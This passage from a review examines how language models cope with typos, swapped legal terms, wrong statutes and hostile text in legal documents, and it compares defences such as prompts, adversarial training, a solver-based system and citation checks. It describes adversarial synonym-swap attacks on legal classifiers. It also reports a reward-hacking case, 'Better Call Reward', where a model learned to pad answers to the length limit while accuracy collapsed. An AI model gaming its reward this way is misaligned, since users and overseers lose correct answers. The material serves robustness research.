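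The table sets the available evidence side by side. Few rows compare people and models on the same material.

| Change or error | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt words | Students read 11–36% more slowly with swapped letters and understood most of the text | GPT-5.4 lost 6–16% of its accuracy on general questions |
| Wrong word that makes sense | Adults corrected 39% of errors of meaning | Gemini models scored lower on law exam questions |
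| Legal synonym | J&H reports no test of lawyers | 5–10% of accuracy lost in J&H |
| Wrong statute number beside the right text | US courts let convictions stand unless the error misled the defendant | No direct test found |
| Inapplicable or altered statute | No matching experiment found | 3–31% of accuracy lost in J&H; 13–32% of answers right with altered EU acts |
| Citation that does not support the claim | Over 800 decisions on fabricated material involve lawyers; the rate of missed errors is unknown | Four models caught over 99% of unrelated cases but only 37–61% of wrong pages |
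| Flaw in a contract | Lawyers 85% accurate in a comparison involving a vendor's software | Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 53% of planted flaws |
| Irrelevant number | Legal professionals shifted their sentences towards it | Jev's sentences shifted in the same direction |
| Sympathetic party | Swayed judges in the war crimes case but not in the car accident case | No effect on GPT-4o; emotion and remorse swayed some simulated jurors |

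## Whether prompts, training or outside checks help

When a lawyer overlooks an error, a colleague, an opponent or an appeal court may still catch it. Anyone who uses a model on legal documents has to arrange similar protection. The easiest option is a better prompt. Training goes further by changing the model itself. Outside checks test the input text or the model's answer without changing the model.

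### Better prompts

In J&H, Hu and colleagues added one of three things to the prompt: the provision of the criminal code closest to the facts, an instruction to reason step by step through the four elements of a crime, or two worked examples. Their main paper reports the effect on only one attack, which inserts elements of a similar crime into the facts, so it is unknown whether the same prompts help against legal synonyms, wrong statutes or stated opinions.

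The table shows the share of accuracy lost (PDR) when the inserted elements came from statute text, the more damaging version of the attack.

| Model | No remedy | Closest provision | Step by step | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 31.3% | 15.8% | 33.4% | 3.2% |
| ChatGLM3 | 12.3% | 5.4% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| LLaMA3 | 36.7% | 12.6% | 33.7% | 33.1% |
| Farui | 12.1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 27.3% |

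Supplying the closest provision helped all four models, probably because it gave them the conditions to compare with the facts. But LLaMA3, which gained most, also lost 31% of its accuracy when the added provision belonged to a similar crime, so this remedy depends on a search that finds the right provision. Step-by-step instructions changed the losses by about three points at most, and increased them for two of the models.

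Hu and colleagues conclude that worked examples cannot improve robustness, but in their table the losses fell for three of the four models, and Baichuan2's nearly disappeared. Only Farui, a model with extra legal training, did worse. The table's caption overstates the benefit of the remedies by describing the models as more robust after them. Across both versions of the attack, the loss grew in eight of 24 comparisons.

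The examples may also have revealed part of the answer. Hu and colleagues describe them as typical cases of "the crime and similar crime". If "the crime" means the correct one, a model could narrow the four options to two. A lawyer with a new case could not choose such examples without already knowing the charge.

Prompts of this kind did little for GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. Chen and colleagues gave it either a step-by-step scaffold or worked examples, then added hostile text to the cases. With either prompt, 54% of initially correct answers went wrong, compared with 56% without one. When GPT-5.2 had to choose among similar statutes, the worked examples reduced the share of cases with a missing article from 39% to 35% but raised the share with a wrong article from 6.4% to 7.5%. The examples seem to have made the model more likely to name articles in general. Zhao and colleagues found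 that adding more examples did not help with typing errors.

### Warning a model about its sources

A prompt can also specify how much a model should trust what it reads. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this on citations of outdated documents in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*. They used internet technical standards instead of statutes because the publisher lists which standard replaced which.

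In each task, a model checked an answer that cited one standard. It received the titles, dates and summaries of that standard and a related one, usually with a line from a record of replacements. The researchers then deleted half of the 48 replacements from the record, which then listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. A legal database that showed the pre-2006 version of Article 134 as current would have the same fault.

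The first three columns of figures show how many of those 24 outdated citations each model caught. The last two show false alarms in 48 other cases, where a newer standard had updated the cited one without replacing it.

| Model | Caught: no record | Caught: faulty record | Caught: faulty record and warning | False alarms: faulty record | False alarms: with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
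| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Every model did worse with the faulty record than with no record. A warning that the record might omit replacements restored nearly all the lost catches for three of the four models, although Claude had lost too few for its recovery to pass the study's corrected significance test. The warning also brought back the false alarms. The record was right in those 48 cases, so checking it against the documents should not have produced more alarms, and the models seem to have ignored the record instead.

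Changing "in force" in the record to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help the models catch the outdated citations they had begun to miss. Shah and colleagues also let the models report that the record and the documents conflicted. Gemini reported a conflict for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, and the other models for at most three.

A warning may work only when the model has other evidence to rely on. The prompt in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* also warned models about misleading details, but the altered EU acts still misled them. Those models had to find the error within the altered text, whereas the models Shah and colleagues tested could see the newer document.

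### Training on altered text

Early work on training used classifiers, small models that predict the outcome of a case from its facts. *Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that Legal-BERT, a model trained on legal documents, relied heavily on punctuation and on function words such as articles and prepositions. The researchers attacked the model by hiding single words or punctuation marks that should not affect the judgment.

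Both of their defences start with a program that extracts who did what to whom from each sentence. One defence feeds the model a condensed version of the case built from these extracts. The other changes the model's attention scores, which determine how much each word draws on every other:

S′ = αS + (1 − α)(S ⊙ A)

Here S holds the original scores, and ⊙ multiplies each one by the matching entry of A. An entry of A is 1 if the program linked the two words and 0 otherwise. Linked pairs therefore keep their full score, while the scores of all other pairs are multiplied by α, a number between 0 and 1.

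*Knowledge is Power* reports that both defences improved robustness by at least 14% on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, but its table of results shows almost no change. When the researchers hid one word, plain Legal-BERT kept its prediction 99.66% of the time, compared with 99.75% with the attention defence and 99.54% with the condensed text. The 14% may refer to a harsher measure that counts cases in which at least one of many hidden words changed the prediction.

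Raj and Devi (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, used a more damaging attack. Their program deletes each word in turn to find those that most affect the model's confidence. It then replaces those words with synonyms until the prediction changes, rejecting any version that scores below 0.5 for similarity in meaning to the original. To defend against the attack, they added such altered cases to the training data with the original labels. For comparison, they also trained on cases machine-translated into French and back. The table shows the accuracy of their strongest model.

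| Court | Clean text | Under attack | Under attack, trained on translations | Under attack, trained on altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | 81.0% | 39.2% | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| US Supreme Court | 78.0% | 43.2% | 45.0% | 61.5% |
| Supreme Court of India | 74.9% | 37.2% | 42.0% | 58.3% |

In Raj and Devi's experiments, training on altered cases recovered about half or more of the lost accuracy and changed accuracy on unaltered text by less than four points. It is unclear whether they generated new attacks against the retrained models. If they reused swaps chosen to fool the original models, the gain would look larger than it is.

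More seriously, no lawyer checked the synonyms. One published example changes "failed to tell" to "faulted to tell", which is harmless. But Baral's experiment with Quebec statutes showed that similarity scores barely change when "must" becomes "may". A model trained to keep its answer after such a swap would learn to ignore a word that decides the case.

No published study appears to have trained a current chatbot on misspelt legal text, swapped legal terms or wrong statutes and then measured the benefit. Hu and colleagues see some promise in the results of Farui, a model with legal training. Of the models compared, Farui lost the least accuracy when given wrong provisions, but it lost up to 35% when given a stated opinion. Farui also differs from the other models in ways besides its legal training, so the comparison cannot show whether that training caused the results.

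In the closest work on newer models, Wang and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, to react to a decisive fact. They fine-tuned the models on 9,181 of their matched pairs, in which a charge holds in one version and fails in the other. Both models scored about 99% on new pairs. The team then wrote four versions of cases from other collections: the full facts, a shorter text with enough evidence, a text without the decisive evidence, and a bare accusation. The fine-tuned models scored about 50% on these and accepted the charge in 94–97% of the cases that lacked sufficient evidence. They had probably learned to recognise how the altered training cases were written.

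Wang and colleagues' own method, PROSE, makes a small one-time change to the model's weights. It searches for a change that reverses wrong guilty verdicts while affecting correct ones as little as possible. In 76% of the pairs where Qwen had wrongly kept a guilty verdict, PROSE corrected that verdict and preserved the pair's correct one. For GLM the figure was 62%. Both models still accepted the charge in nearly half of the cases with insufficient evidence.

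Training can also make a model worse if it rewards the wrong thing. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded Qwen3-8B for surface features of its answers. The reward rose steadily while accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%, because the model had learned to write up to the length limit and left no room for the line with the answer.

Another approach is to train the search system so that fewer wrong statutes reach the model. *Beyond Case Law* trained one on 13,331 questions, each paired with provisions that shared its vocabulary but did not answer it. Afterwards, the first ten results still contained only 57% of the provisions needed. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (2026) tested whether training, retrieval or a combination best helped a small model cite Ontario's tenancy law. The combination scored highest, but it got only 13 of 27 citations exactly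 right, and its lead over the alternatives was within the margin of error.

### A solver that tests each condition

LexGuard, which Chen and colleagues built around GPT-5.2, takes the decision on whether a rule applies away from the language model. It works in three steps:

1. A language model translates statutes into logical conditions. Automatic tests then look for contradictory or overly broad rules and try the rules on known cases.
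2. Two agents, each a separately instructed copy of GPT-5.2, read the case. The "prosecutor" looks for facts that support liability and the "defence" for missing elements and exceptions. Both have to link every fact to a passage in the text, and both propose articles that might apply.
3. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, compares the facts with the conditions of each proposed article. It discards articles whose conditions fail. If the agents' facts conflict, it identifies the conflict and the agents try again.

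Chen and colleagues write each rule in the form "article conditions ∧ clause conditions ⇒ penalty range", where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "leads to". The article conditions cover the general kind of conduct, and the clause conditions cover details such as intent or the size of the loss. In simplified form, Zhao's case would look like this:

| Article | Condition | Fact | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114, arson | A fire that endangers public safety | The belt caught fire and the fire spread | Yes |
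| 114, arson | Intent | Zhao negligently failed to wet the belt | No |
| 134, accident | Breach of safety rules at work | He cut steel above a dry belt | Yes |
| 134, accident | Negligence | He negligently failed to wet the belt | Yes |
| 134, accident | Serious result, such as a loss of at least one million yuan | Three million yuan | Yes |

The solver rejects arson because one condition is not met, and it accepts the accident offence. Attaching the arson article to the case should not change the result, since the solver checks every proposed article against its own copy of the law. LexGuard therefore mainly helps with inapplicable and altered statutes. It could also help with synonyms if the agents record "carelessly" and "negligently" as the same mental state.

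But the solver uses only the facts that the agents report. If a typing error had reduced the loss to 300,000 yuan, the solver would reject the accident offence just as conclusively. Its copy of the law can also be out of date.

LexGuard improved on unaided GPT-5.2 in all of Chen and colleagues' main tests:

| Score | GPT-5.2 | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Exact set of statutes after a material change | 69.1% | 77.0% |
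| Set of statutes unchanged after hostile text | 5.7% | 26.0% |
| Correct answers spoiled by hostile text | 56.3% | 49.9% |
| Exactly right choice among similar statutes | 58.6% | 88.7% |

LexGuard's largest gain over GPT-5.2 is on similar statutes, but the two systems may not have been tested on the same cases, because LexGuard's percentages are consistent with a sample of 62 and GPT-5.2's with a sample of 391. LexGuard also remains seriously vulnerable to hostile text, which turned half of its initially correct answers into wrong ones.

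Some of Chen and colleagues' other figures are hard to reconcile. In the main results, LexGuard was right both before and after the hostile text in 15.7% of cases, but in the breakdown by type of attack, it was right beforehand in at most 11.4%. On offence-defining articles, unaided GPT-5.2 has an F1 score of 75.5% in one table and 69.9% in another. That 5.6-point difference is larger than LexGuard's 3.5-point lead in the first table.

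The solver seems to matter. Without it, LexGuard's F1 fell from 79.0% to 61.0%, below GPT-5.2 on its own, so the opposing agents made the results worse when nothing checked their claims. The solver also makes LexGuard miss some relevant law. LexGuard proposed fewer wrong offence-defining articles than GPT-5.2 but found 77% of the correct ones, while GPT-5.2 found 81%. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025), which describes an earlier system of this kind, notes that a solver may reject provisions that apply only marginally.

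LexGuard gave no answer in about 12% of the 296 cases that Chen and colleagues break down by type of edit, and the scores exclude these unanswered cases. The system handles statutes but not case law, and it cannot fully represent rules that legislators deliberately left vague. An average case takes about ten calls to the language model and 107 seconds, and costs eight US cents, which is cheap for a single case file but slow for someone who wants a quick answer.

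### Correcting the spelling first

None of these systems repairs the text. Typing errors still lower the scores of even the largest models in *Brittlebench* by several points, so it seems sensible to run a spelling corrector before the model reads a document. But the corrector could change something that was right.

*Chinese Spelling Correction* (2025), a survey, reports that language models tend to replace uncommon but correct expressions with common ones, and also alter names and date formats. Legal terms are often uncommon, so a corrector could change "negligently" to "carelessly" and create the same synonym error that lowered accuracy in J&H. The survey adds that language models are poor at matching Chinese characters by sound, although most Chinese typing errors involve characters that sound alike. They would therefore have difficulty correcting a mix-up between the two words pronounced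 *dingjin*, one meaning a deposit and the other an advance payment.

*CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested error correction on professional Chinese texts, including legal ones, with planted language errors and factual errors, such as wrong figures and outdated regulations. In texts with only factual errors, the model GLM-4.7 found 38% of the errors, and 24% of its changes were right. With search results to consult, it found 78%, and 53% of its changes were right, while the rest were mistaken or unnecessary.

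Real documents would probably be harder to correct. Kai and colleagues' test texts contain about 49 errors per 10,000 characters. When they ran three commercial proofreading products on published texts, mostly from government websites, they could confirm only about four per 10,000. They also found that a model's corrections are less often right when the text is cleaner, so in a carefully drafted contract, a corrector could easily introduce more errors than it removes.

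A corrector can also make a false statement look sound. Kai and colleagues describe a sentence in an existing dataset that called the US constitution an example of "flexible line law". The official correction changed this to "flexible constitution", which fixes the characters but not the legal error, since lawyers usually class the US constitution as rigid.

Automatic correction suits typos like "neglignetly", where the writer could only have meant one word. For a number, a date, a "not" or a term of art, it is safer for a program to flag the problem and let a person choose the correction. No published study appears to have measured whether correcting a document before a model reads it improves the model's legal answers.

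### Checking statute numbers and dates

A program can check a citation without a language model if the right database is available. In Zhao's case, it could fetch the official text of Article 114 and compare it with the text supplied under that number. A mismatch would show that either the number was wrong or the wording had been altered. A correctly quoted arson article would pass even if it didn't fit the facts of the case, because the program compares only the text.

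*From Judgments to Issues* checks the citations in summaries of court judgments. A program gives each cited law or case a standard identifier and looks for the same identifier in the original judgment. This catches citations that the model invented, but if the judgment contains the wrong number, a summary that repeats it will still pass.

A lookup can also test whether a law was in force on a given date. Shah and colleagues included one as a baseline. With the complete record, it caught all 48 outdated citations and raised no false alarms. It caught none of the 24 citations whose replacement was missing from the damaged record. The language models could catch many of those, but only when they relied on the documents instead of the record.

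Checks of how a citation looks are much weaker. In *Better Call Reward*, every case name the badly trained model produced in the final test had a plausible form, so such a check would have rejected none of them.

Language models with search tools can check things a lookup can't, such as whether a case supports the claim it is cited for. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from US appeal briefs and added false case descriptions written by language models. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84% of the errors but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Its F1 score of 55% implies that about six in ten of the citations it flagged were sound, so a lawyer would have to recheck many good ones. Checking an excerpt took about 15 steps on average.

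Liu and colleagues' test, like Verma's, covers citations of cases, not statutes. GPT-5 sometimes failed because it couldn't access court opinions or their page numbers. Liu and colleagues point out that people without a lawyer have the same difficulty, because they seldom subscribe to the commercial databases that hold this material.
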